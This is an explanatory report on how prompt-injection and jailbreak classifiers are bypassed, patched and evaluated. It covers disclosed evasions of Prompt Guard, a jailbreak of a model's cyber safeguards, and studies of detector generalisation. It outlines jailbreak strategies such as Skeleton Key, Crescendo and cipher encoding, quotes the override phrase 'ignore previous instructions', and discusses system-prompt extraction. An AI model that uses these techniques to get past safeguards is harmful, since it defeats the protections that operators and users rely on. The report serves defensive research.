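Meta's Prompt Guard classifiers, which anyone can download, are designed to detect injections and jailbreaks. On 29 July 2024, the security company Robust Intelligence disclosed a weakness in the first version in *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024). SC Media reported that the company had told Meta and opened a GitHub issue only the week before. Meta acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. The security company Mindgard reported further weaknesses to Meta on 11 March 2025 and published them two days later in *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025).

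*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of injection detectors, dates the second version of Prompt Guard to 2025, so at least five months passed between the first disclosure and the new version. The attack may have been covered before or after the new version came out. Meta could have repaired the first version in the meantime, and a new version doesn't necessarily catch the attacks that defeated the old one.

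Because there was so little warning before publication, the lag after publication was nearly the full lag. Adoption can also take indefinitely long, because Meta can't replace a copy that a customer has already installed. *Passing the Test You Trained On* still included the original version among its detectors in October 2026.

### The Fable 5 classifier

The fullest public account of a classifier update after a disclosed attack concerns a jailbreak. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model with classifiers that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners.

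Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to withhold both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone.

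In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the letter contained no details and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases if applied to every company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the finding had taken its product off the market.

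Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Eighteen days passed between the order and the announcement of the new classifier, but this doesn't measure training time. Anthropic hasn't published the date of Amazon's report or the dates training began and ended. During the same period, it was also reviewing the evidence with the government and waiting for a decision it didn't control, so the classifier might have been ready long before the end of June.

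Anthropic runs the classifier itself, so every user had it as soon as the model came back. Nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 during the suspension, but customers also lost access to the model for 19 days.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, but doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how often the old classifier blocked them. It also gives no figure for variants, so the result doesn't show that the classifier covers the whole family of attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but this is an overall judgement and doesn't supply the missing figures.

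### Deciding what to fix first

A developer with many reports has to decide which ones can wait. Cisco's priority formula helps analysts choose which published attacks to read about. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for a later decision, how urgently to respond to a jailbreak that someone has found. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores are added together to set the level:

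- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. For example, they can raise it if no fix is possible soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

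A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. Before anyone knew of it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores zero for capability gain.

Disclosure also affects the level. A technique known only to a trusted reporter scores zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score, so a report can move up the queue on the day the researcher publishes the technique. This is a sensible way to ration staff time, but it gives privately reported attacks a lower priority and may lengthen the part of the lag that the public can't see.

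The scale also favours Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, there was little or no capability gain, and the finding that led to a 19-day suspension would rank near the bottom of the scale. A government might reasonably give more weight to someone having got past the safeguards within days of release.

Prompt injections would need a different scale. EchoLeak gave an attacker a company's private data but no new hacking ability, so it would probably score zero for capability gain. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on the standard scale for software vulnerabilities, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

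A severity level shortens the lag only if it comes with a deadline. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one in active use against power grids, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The promise sets a time for starting deployment but not for finishing it, and it doesn't cover less severe jailbreaks.

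### Does anyone measure the lag?

Researchers measure this kind of delay systematically for ordinary software. The Zero Day Initiative reports vulnerabilities to software companies, gives the companies 120 days to fix each one, and publishes the dates. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) analysed 1,417 of its advisories. For the vulnerabilities that companies fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians are close to the 120-day limit, so the deadline probably influences how fast companies work.

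Attackers are much faster. The same study used a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Among those added within 90 days of publication, the median delay was two to five days in each year from 2022 to 2026. The figure leaves out vulnerabilities that attackers took up later or never used, but it shows why a customer who waits months for an update may be exposed for most of the period that matters.

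No comparable series appears to exist for prompt injection detectors. The public record contains dated product fixes without classifier results, dated detector updates that don't name any attacks, and one well-described classifier update for a jailbreak. None of these gives all four waits for a single injection.

The dated injections in *BrowseSafe++* give some idea of how quickly new kinds of attack appear. The paper classifies each injection by attack type, position on the page and goal, and counts 481 combinations seen by the end of 2025. The first three quarters of 2026 added 42, 72 and 19 more, for a total of 614. But the dates record when a browser agent encountered each attack, which may be long before or after anyone disclosed it, so they don't show how long a disclosed attack takes to be covered.

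To measure coverage lag directly, a researcher would need a list of disclosed attacks with the dates they were privately reported, a set of variants of each attack, and access to every version of a detector. The researcher could then find the first version that catches the required share of the variants at an acceptable false-positive rate. The lag would be the time from the private report to that version's release, plus the time customers took to adopt it. Model Armor's numbered versions make part of this possible, at least until Google retires versions 1 and 2 in December 2026.

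## Does an update catch reworded versions of the disclosed attack?

A developer can easily check whether an updated detector catches the exact text in a researcher's report. Attackers can reword that text, so the detector also needs to catch variants of the attack.

### What each kind of update carries over

Text rules rarely catch anything but near-identical wording, while adding an attack to a store of embeddings can also catch texts with a similar meaning. But a stored copy of the fake administrator's notice may not help if the next notice is one line in a ten-page document, because the embedding of the whole document mostly reflects the other lines.

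Retraining on many variants of an attack teaches a classifier to detect whatever those variants have in common, which may be incidental to the attack. If every variant is a fake notice about a security upgrade, the classifier may miss a fake notice about payroll.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* argues that methods based on stored attacks generalize only weakly to variants of those attacks. Munirathinam's detector still missed most of the paraphrased injections in deepset, which is consistent with that claim. However, it compared individual words, and a detector that compared embeddings might have done better.

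The case for retraining depends on successful attacks resembling each other. Akinrele and Gowda cite a 2025 study in which Pathade categorised over 1,400 jailbreaks and found that many worked on several models. Pathade inferred that successful attacks often share structure or meaning. The finding is weak support for this, because one prompt can work on several models without resembling any other prompt. Training a detector on some variants of an attack and testing it on new ones is a more direct test.

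### Rapid Response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of generating many variants from a few observed attacks and using them to update a defence. Google uses the same idea when it generates synthetic variants of disclosed injections, but *Rapid Response* tested the method only on jailbreaks.

Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak strategies and made an altered version of each, to imitate attackers who adapt a known attack.

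| Strategy | Original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model revises a request until the target answers it | Also disguises some of the words |
| ReNeLLM | Places a disguised request in a table or program to complete | Places it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer begins |
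| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in one of two common codes | Uses Morse code |

They ran the original strategies on 100 harmful requests to get training examples and on 100 different requests to get a test set. They used another 100 requests for the test set of altered versions. The paper calls the altered versions "out-of-distribution", but each still uses the basic mechanism of its original strategy, so it is a variant within the same family.

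To simulate an early response, the researchers gave each defence only a few successful attacks per strategy, sometimes just one. They then had Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model, try 1,000 times per strategy to write further attacks. Each time, the model summarised the strategy in an example and applied it to a different harmful request.

Many of these attempts failed. One supposed cipher attack decoded to a muddled question about secure access to a network. Another, based on Skeleton Key, became a request for instructions to make a device that warns a community of an emergency. Labeling such texts as attacks in the training data teaches a classifier to flag harmless requests.

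The researchers used the examples and generated attacks to update five defences:

- **Text rules:** another language model wrote a regular expression for each attack, with up to five tries to make it match the attack without matching known harmless prompts.
- **Fine-tuned classifier:** they retrained Llama Guard 2, a classifier with eight billion parameters, on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
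- **Embedding classifier:** they trained a logistic regression on the embeddings of attacks and harmless prompts.
- **Retrieved examples:** they left Llama Guard 2 unchanged but showed it the five stored attacks most similar to each input.
- **Defensive suffix:** a language model wrote a reminder to add to the user's prompt, so this defence changed the main model's input and did not detect anything.

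The fine-tuned classifier did best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for the altered ones, averaged across three main models. If 500 attacks of each kind had succeeded before the update, about two original and 32 altered attacks would still succeed.

Text rules also did well on the original strategies, cutting the success rate more than fifteenfold after one example. On the altered versions, however, both the text rules and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect than the fine-tuned classifier did. The embedding classifier's drop suggests that matching attacks by meaning generalizes less well than one might hope, at least for attacks that change the encoding. Llama Guard 2 held up better when shown similar examples.

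Generating more attacks helped more than using a better generator. With only repeated copies of the one observed example of each strategy, 12% of attacks on the combined test sets got past the fine-tuned classifier and produced a harmful answer. With 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, about 1.3% did. Moving from the weakest generator model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, though some stronger models in between did worse than weaker ones.

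### How far the result can be trusted

Llama-3.1-70B wrote the training variants, but separate attack software generated the test attacks, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the model's writing style. However, the same software had also produced the observed examples. ReNeLLM, for instance, uses ready-made scenarios, so some test attacks probably shared long passages with the training data. The 99.6% reduction is therefore better evidence that the classifier catches repeated templates than that it catches paraphrases.

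The result for altered versions is more relevant to rewording, but it is also limited because Peng and colleagues trained one classifier on all six strategies together. The altered version of PAIR uses the same kinds of disguises as the original version of ReNeLLM, so the classifier had already trained on them. A company updating its detector after a single disclosure might see a smaller benefit.

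These figures are also attack success rates against the classifier and the main model together, so they don't give the classifier's own detection rate. Google's tests of whole products have the same limitation.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect on harmless requests with WildChat, a collection of messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. Every defence made the system refuse more of these requests, and the fine-tuned classifier added the fewest refusals. The researchers had set the classifier's threshold so that the refusal rate on the training data stayed the same. They acknowledge that fine-tuning on WildChat messages probably helped the classifier on this test.

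Ordinary chat messages are also an easy test for this update because few people write to a chatbot in cipher. A classifier that flagged every ciphered message would catch the Morse variants and raise hardly any false alarms on WildChat, but it would often flag legitimate messages in an application for puzzle enthusiasts.

### Later versions of the method

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a production system at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, that addresses this weakness. For each new jailbreak technique, Sangfor's staff collect at least 30 examples. A language model turns these into rewriting rules, such as how to recast a sentence in classical Chinese, and the system applies the rules to ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless. Each update uses about 4,000 generated texts, half of them harmless. Both halves have the same unusual form, so the classifier can't rely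 on form alone to tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

The system also checks that the harmful texts cover ten categories of harm, and selects training examples based on the current classifier's mistakes. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process the system replaced. Over two months, the system completed updates for 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over.

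Sangfor's updated classifier outperformed fixed classifiers with up to nine billion parameters on three new jailbreak techniques and three new categories of harmful content. It also beat another adaptive classifier, which is a more informative comparison because the fixed classifiers had not been trained on these threats. Sangfor has released nine test sets for the threats, so other researchers can check the result.

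*AdaptiveGuard* measured how many update steps a classifier needs to reach its best detection rate across a series of jailbreak attacks. Its own classifier, which has only 137 million parameters and updates when an input looks unlike its training data, took between 2 and 38 steps, with a median of 2. Llama Guard took a median of 4. These numbers measure only how quickly a classifier reaches its best rate, which may still be too low.

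*DARWIN* (2026) keeps training a classifier on the output of an attack generator that changes over time, and reports an average detection rate of 95.0% on nine safety benchmarks. That average covers many kinds of harmful prompt and doesn't show whether training on one disclosed attack helps the classifier detect its variants.

### Would it work for prompt injection?

No published study appears to have repeated *Rapid Response* with prompt injections. *PromptSleuth* (2025) provides the closest evidence, which is less encouraging. It reports that most injection defences are accurate on the datasets their developers built but notably less accurate on new or more varied ones. It attributes the drop to overfitting to known patterns and proposes a detector that looks for the attacker's goal, which stays the same when the wording changes. However, a new dataset can contain new attack families as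 well as new wordings, so the drop doesn't show how much rewording alone matters.

Updates may also work less well against injections than against jailbreaks. Every jailbreak in *Rapid Response* contained a harmful request, which the classifier could recognise even when the strategy changed. Variants of an injection may share only the attempt to redirect the model, and Biswas found that existing classifiers respond less to this than to harmful wording.

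With indirect injections, the surrounding document also changes from one attack to the next. A useful repeat of the experiment would start with one disclosed injection, generate variants of it inside many kinds of document, and test the detector on injections written by other people. It would also need harmless documents that contain ordinary instructions, since false alarms on WildChat messages are a poor guide to false alarms on emails or manuals.

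### Near-duplicates

An updated detector can seem better at catching reworded attacks than it is if the test examples are too similar to its training examples. Many attack datasets repeat the same text with a different request or a few changed words, and public datasets also copy examples from one another. If a developer combines these datasets and picks test examples at random, some will be nearly identical to training examples.

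Suppose a test set has 100 attacks. 80 are near-copies of attacks in the training data, and the other 20 are new. The updated detector catches all 80 near-copies and 10 of the new attacks. Its measured detection rate is 90%, but its rate on new attacks is 50%.

If the detector catches every copy, the measured rate is

D = c + (1 − c)d

where c is the share of copies and d is the detection rate on new attacks. With c = 0.8, large differences in d almost disappear:

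| New attacks caught | Detection rate on new attacks | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 80% |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 85% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 90% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 95% |

A detector that has only memorised its training data scores 80%. The detector in the last row catches three times as many new attacks as the one in the second row, but its measured rate is only ten points higher.

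Removing the copies gives a fairer estimate but leaves a small test set. If a detector catches 10 of 20 attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 27% and 73%. Copies among the harmless texts similarly make the false-positive rate look too low.

Testing a detector on copies of the disclosed attack is still useful, because a few templates accounted for most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. Developers can report detection rates for copies and new wordings separately.

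### The Gate AI evaluation

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, tried to measure this kind of inflation. They work for Constellation Network, which makes the detector they tested. They combined 12,111 examples from 16 public benchmarks, covering direct and indirect prompt injections, jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and harmless prompts.

They divided the examples into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test set. They did this in two ways. The ordinary split assigned examples to parts individually, while the grouped split kept near-duplicates together so that none could appear on both sides. The difference in F1 score between the two estimates how much the copies helped:

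ΔF1 = F1(ordinary split) − F1(grouped split)

To find near-duplicates, Goehausen and Sousa compared the five-character strings in each text. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of strings two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. They grouped texts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more.

For example, "ignore previous instructions" contains 24 five-character strings. Adding an exclamation mark creates one more, so the two versions share 24 of 25 strings, a similarity of 0.96, and the split keeps them in the same group. A paraphrase of the same length that has only the word "instructions" in common shares 9 of 39 strings, a similarity of 0.23, so the split treats it as unrelated. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that the grouping can miss attacks that are heavily paraphrased, translated or encoded.

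On the ordinary split, the detector caught 95.4% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.0%. The paper doesn't report ΔF1, so readers can't tell how much of this result depends on near-duplicates. It also mentions a paraphrase test for measuring how much the detector's final stage relies on particular words, but gives no result. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) describes the grouped split as a safeguard against inflated scores, but doesn't report ΔF1 either.

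The published check with shuffled labels can't show whether the detector's training data contained copies of the test attacks. Goehausen and Sousa compared the detector's verdicts with randomly reassigned labels and got an AUC of 0.515, close to chance. Any detector would score close to chance on that comparison, with or without such copies. Constellation Network instead describes the check as retraining the final stage on shuffled labels. That version wouldn't reveal copies either, because shuffling gives two copies of the same attack unrelated labels, so memorising one no longer helps the detector classify the other.

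A more useful test retrained the final stage without one benchmark at a time, then tested it on the benchmark left out. The F1 score fell from 97.4% to 94.6%. Some of that drop may come from the training data no longer containing near-duplicates of test examples from the same benchmark, and some from differences between benchmarks. Examples that appear in more than one benchmark could still inflate the lower score.

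Goehausen and Sousa consider another kind of leakage their biggest unmeasured risk. The underlying language models' training data almost certainly includes the public benchmarks, so a model may have been trained on the test attacks before anyone made it into a detector. No split of the benchmarks can fix this. They suggest testing on attacks that appeared after the underlying model's training data ended, as newly disclosed attacks normally would have.

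### Testing an update

The Gate AI evaluation compares one version of a detector with its competitors, so it doesn't measure what an update adds. To measure that, a tester needs variants of the attack that weren't used in the update. The best variants come from people who have read the disclosure but haven't seen the training data. A different language model is a cheaper source, though two models may produce similar phrases if they were trained on similar text. Someone also has to check that each variant still works, since a generator that fails as often as the one in *Rapid Response* would fill the test with harmless texts labelled as attacks.

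To measure what an update adds, testers should run the old and new versions of the detector on the same reworded variants of the attack. Suppose the old version catches 120 of 200 variants and the new version catches 150. The new detection rate is 75%, but the update added only 15 percentage points. Anthropic's figure for the jailbreak technique reported against Fable 5 does not include this comparison.

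The tester also has to fix the threshold for each version before looking at the results. In the Gate AI evaluation, the best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 depending on which part of the data Goehausen and Sousa used to choose it. For some comparisons with competitors, they chose the threshold using the same examples they then scored, which they acknowledge slightly overstates their detector's performance.

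Using the same threshold for both versions of the detector isn't always fair, because retraining can shift all the scores. A tester can instead use a separate set of harmless texts to choose a threshold for each version that gives the same false-positive rate, such as 0.5%. If customers will keep their old threshold when they upgrade, the tester should also report results at that threshold.

A test that uses a fixed set of variants still doesn't cover attackers who learn from failure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of most existing tests. The study used a language model to revise prompt injections over hundreds of rounds, in more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. It didn't compare a detector before and after an update, but its method could be used to do so. A tester would give the attacker the disclosed injection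 and the same number of attempts against each version of the detector, then count the working variants that got past each one.

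## Does an update catch kinds of attack that were not in the training data?

Retraining a detector on variants of a disclosed attack can help it catch more attacks from the same family, but the next attack may come from a different family. Researchers estimate how well a detector would handle such an attack by leaving some data out of training and testing on it afterwards. Their results range from almost perfect detection to little better than chance, partly because they leave out different data.

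### Two ways of leaving data out

In a held-out-dataset test, a researcher:

1. collects several datasets;
2. sets one aside and trains a detector on the rest;
3. fixes the threshold without using the dataset set aside;
4. runs the detector on that dataset and records the errors;
5. repeats this with each dataset in turn, training a new detector every time.

If Dᵢ is the dataset set aside, the result is

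Rᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the detector trained without Dᵢ and M is a measure such as accuracy or AUC.

A held-out-family test follows the same steps but leaves out a family of attacks instead of a dataset. To test a detector on persona attacks, for example, the researcher removes them from every dataset and trains the detector on the remaining families, such as cancellations and invented turns. The researcher then measures the share of persona attacks that the detector catches.

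| Test | Left out of training | Often the same in training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | Individual examples | Source, format, family of attack |
| Held-out dataset | Everything from one source | Family of attack |
| Held-out family | Every example of one mechanism | Source, format, harmless texts |

A good result on a held-out dataset shows that a detector works on text from a new source, but not that it would catch a new kind of attack. Several public datasets contain attempts to cancel instructions, so when one is held out, the detector can still learn from similar attacks in the others. A bad result may mean that the detector failed to recognise the attacks, or that the people who built the dataset labelled borderline texts differently from the training data.

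Testing a detector on a family of attacks held out of its training data is a more direct measure, but families are hard to separate. Many injection templates mix techniques, so removing everything labelled as a persona attack may leave personas in templates with other labels. Also, if the harmless texts used in training and testing come from the same source, the test measures the false-positive rate only on familiar material.

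### Eighteen datasets, left out in turn

Fomin's held-out-dataset test used about 105,000 examples, 47% of them attacks. The attacks include prompt injections, jailbreaks, and attempts to extract hidden information. The examples came from 18 datasets, but Fomin treated two of these as one because they share a goal and a system prompt. Of the resulting 17, six contain only attacks, five only harmless texts, and six both.

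The detector was a linear probe on a language model's hidden states. AUC measures how well a detector's scores separate attacks from harmless inputs, so it can't be calculated for the 11 datasets that contain only attacks or only harmless inputs. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all the held-out tests. Those scores come from 17 separately trained classifiers whose scales may differ a little, which could lower the pooled AUC slightly.

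The drop in AUC that Fomin found with Llama-3.1-8B also appeared with three other models, and its size was hard to predict from results on the ordinary split.

| Model supplying the hidden states | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On unfamiliar datasets, the smallest Qwen model's classifier scored a harmless input above an attack in about 171 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with 88 for Llama. A developer who compared the classifiers only on the ordinary split would have seen no reason to avoid that Qwen model.

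The drop also varied between datasets. The next table covers the six datasets that come with an official test set. The two columns are based on different samples from each dataset, so the differences between them are approximate.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy after training on the same source | Accuracy when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, instruction hijacking, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
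| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | Direct injections, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron emails contain no attacks, so every error the classifier makes on them is a false positive. Its error rate was 0.8% when it had trained on Enron and 17.4% when it had not. A company that applied such a detector to email for the first time could get false alarms on about one message in six, even without any new kind of attack.

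A high detection rate on a held-out dataset can also mislead. The Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which arrive in the responses of an agent's tools. But every InjecAgent example is an attack, so a classifier that flagged all tool output would have scored 100%. The five harmless datasets would not have exposed this flaw, because they contain emails and ordinary prompts. The result also depended heavily on the model, since the same method on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the attacks.

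### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

A classifier can learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. Every example in Mosscap is an attack with the same system prompt about a secret password. A classifier that learned to flag this prompt would classify every Mosscap example correctly without learning anything about extraction attempts, and what it learned would not help it detect attacks in another dataset.

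Fomin tested how easy the datasets were to tell apart by training a separate classifier to name the dataset from the hidden states. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

Fomin then looked for individual signals that depended on one dataset. A tool called a sparse autoencoder split the hidden states into many features, each of which ideally represents a single concept. For each feature, Fomin calculated its retention:

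rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out of training. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.05, so nearly all of its apparent usefulness came from that dataset.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 on Llama and 22 did on Gemma. The count depends on the cut-off chosen, and on Llama it would be seven at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. Some of these low-retention features also looked useful by a simpler check, because they appeared much more often in attacks than in harmless texts.

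One possible remedy is to delete the information that identifies the dataset. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the hidden states that best distinguished the datasets, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Detection of attacks in LLMail-Inject rose by 21.4 points, but detection in InjecAgent fell by 34.4, so some of the deleted information was also useful for recognising attacks. Six other remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by at most one point.

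There is strong evidence that classifiers can use the dataset's identity, but it is unclear how much of the drop this causes. Deleting the 14 suspect features on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that those features cause the drop.

### What related attacks add to training

Fomin also held out whole categories of attack from training. Comparing this with the held-out-dataset test gives a rough idea of how much an update can help detect unfamiliar attacks. Holding out only LLMail-Inject, for example, leaves two other collections of indirect injections in the training data, while holding out the whole category leaves none.

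| Category | Accuracy with related datasets in training | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |

Training on one collection of harmful requests helped the classifier a lot with another, but training on other collections of indirect injections added less than one percentage point on average. The classifier caught 9.9 percentage points fewer of the LLMail-Inject attacks when the other two collections were in its training data. Since the average still rose, detection must have improved on at least one of those two. A developer who adds a new set of indirect injections therefore can't assume that it will help with the next set.

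An attack's category also doesn't predict whether the classifier will catch it. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when they were held out of training. Among indirect injections, its accuracy was 98.9% on InjecAgent and 63.1% on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables.

### Existing guardrails on indirect attacks

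Detectors already in use also missed most indirect injections. Fomin ran three of them on the same data: Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard (which is designed to catch harmful content) and Llama-3.1-8B as a judge. The table compares them with the held-out probe at a threshold of 0.9.

| Inputs flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Judge | Fomin's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
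| Attacks through an agent's tools | n/a | n/a | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Extraction attempts | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Harmless texts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard couldn't process the descriptions of an agent's tools, so the judge was the only existing guardrail tested on attacks in those descriptions. Prompt Guard 2 also ran at a much lower false-positive rate than the probe, which explains some of its misses. Protect AI's second classifier, tested separately, caught 8% of indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 4.2%.

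The judge scored low largely because of its prompt. On a smaller test of indirect injections, it caught 11.0% with the original prompt. Mentioning indirect injection in the prompt raised this to 23.5%, and adding three examples raised it to 46.0%, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Telling the judge to act as a security analyst raised detection to 93.0%, but it then flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. A developer can extend a judge to a new kind of attack without retraining it, but a change in the prompt's wording can also make the judge unusable.

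### The best detector depends on the test

Akinrele and Gowda kept three test sets entirely out of training and threshold selection. Their training pool of 694 examples had 504 harmful prompts and 190 harmless ones. It combined harmful requests and jailbreaks from AdvBench and JailbreakBench with injections from deepset. The unfamiliar test sets were:

- 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca;
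- 339 prompt injections from a dataset called rlchar9 and the 339 harmless prompts with trigger words in NotInject;
- 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts from Qualifire.

Akinrele and Gowda treat Qualifire as an injection benchmark, although Fomin lists its attacks as jailbreaks and role-play.

The comparison covered word weights, embeddings, two fine-tuned transformers, and hybrids that added hand-written rules for overrides, fake roles and disguises. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts.

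| Detector | Familiar sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | rlchar9 and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Embeddings | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings with rules | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa with rules | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The word-weight model did worst on familiar sources and on HarmBench, but best on the injections from rlchar9. Akinrele and Gowda explain that those injections often contain explicit override vocabulary, so single words and word pairs were enough to detect them. Adding hand-written flags for override phrases lowered the model's score there from 0.81 to 0.62, probably because many harmless NotInject prompts contain the same phrases.

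On Qualifire, a hybrid of embeddings and rules came first and the transformers came last, partly because Akinrele and Gowda chose the threshold on familiar data and did not adjust it. RoBERTa separated attacks from harmless prompts better than the embeddings did (AUC 0.84 against 0.80), but its old threshold was a poor fit for the new data.

Resetting the threshold might recover part of that loss, but not enough for a customer who tolerates few false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks from familiar sources, but none of the researchers' own detectors caught more than 12% of the attacks in Qualifire. Protect AI's second classifier, which the researchers didn't retrain, was similarly uneven. It scored 0.72 on Qualifire and 0.45 on the test with NotInject, where it caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

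The training pool was so small that the exact rankings could easily change with different training data. Across three versions of the training data, DeBERTa detected an average of 60% of the rlchar9 injections at a 5% false-positive rate, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. The HarmBench test also provides little evidence about overrides, because it consists of harmful requests, which don't have to override any instructions.

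### A near-perfect score on unfamiliar families

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better result. Its detector, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to extract a hidden system prompt over a series of messages. It links each message to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. A classifier then classifies the resulting network by its shape and the strength of its links, without using the text.

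The researchers tested the classifier on four families of attack in turn: rephrased requests, prompts optimised by a search program, prompts from a trained attacking agent, and mutated copies of earlier prompts. Each time, they trained it on the other three families and tested it on about 2,000 networks, half from the family left out of training and half harmless. It detected 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false positives. It missed attacks only in the search-program family, where it caught 99.9%.

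The four families produce messages in different ways, but Nayan and colleagues used all of them to extract system prompts, and each produces many similar messages. The classifier detects only this similarity, so it could still learn most of what it needed when one family was held out. For this detector, the four might reasonably count as one family. The harmless prompts in the training and test sets also came from a single pool, which made false alarms less likely.

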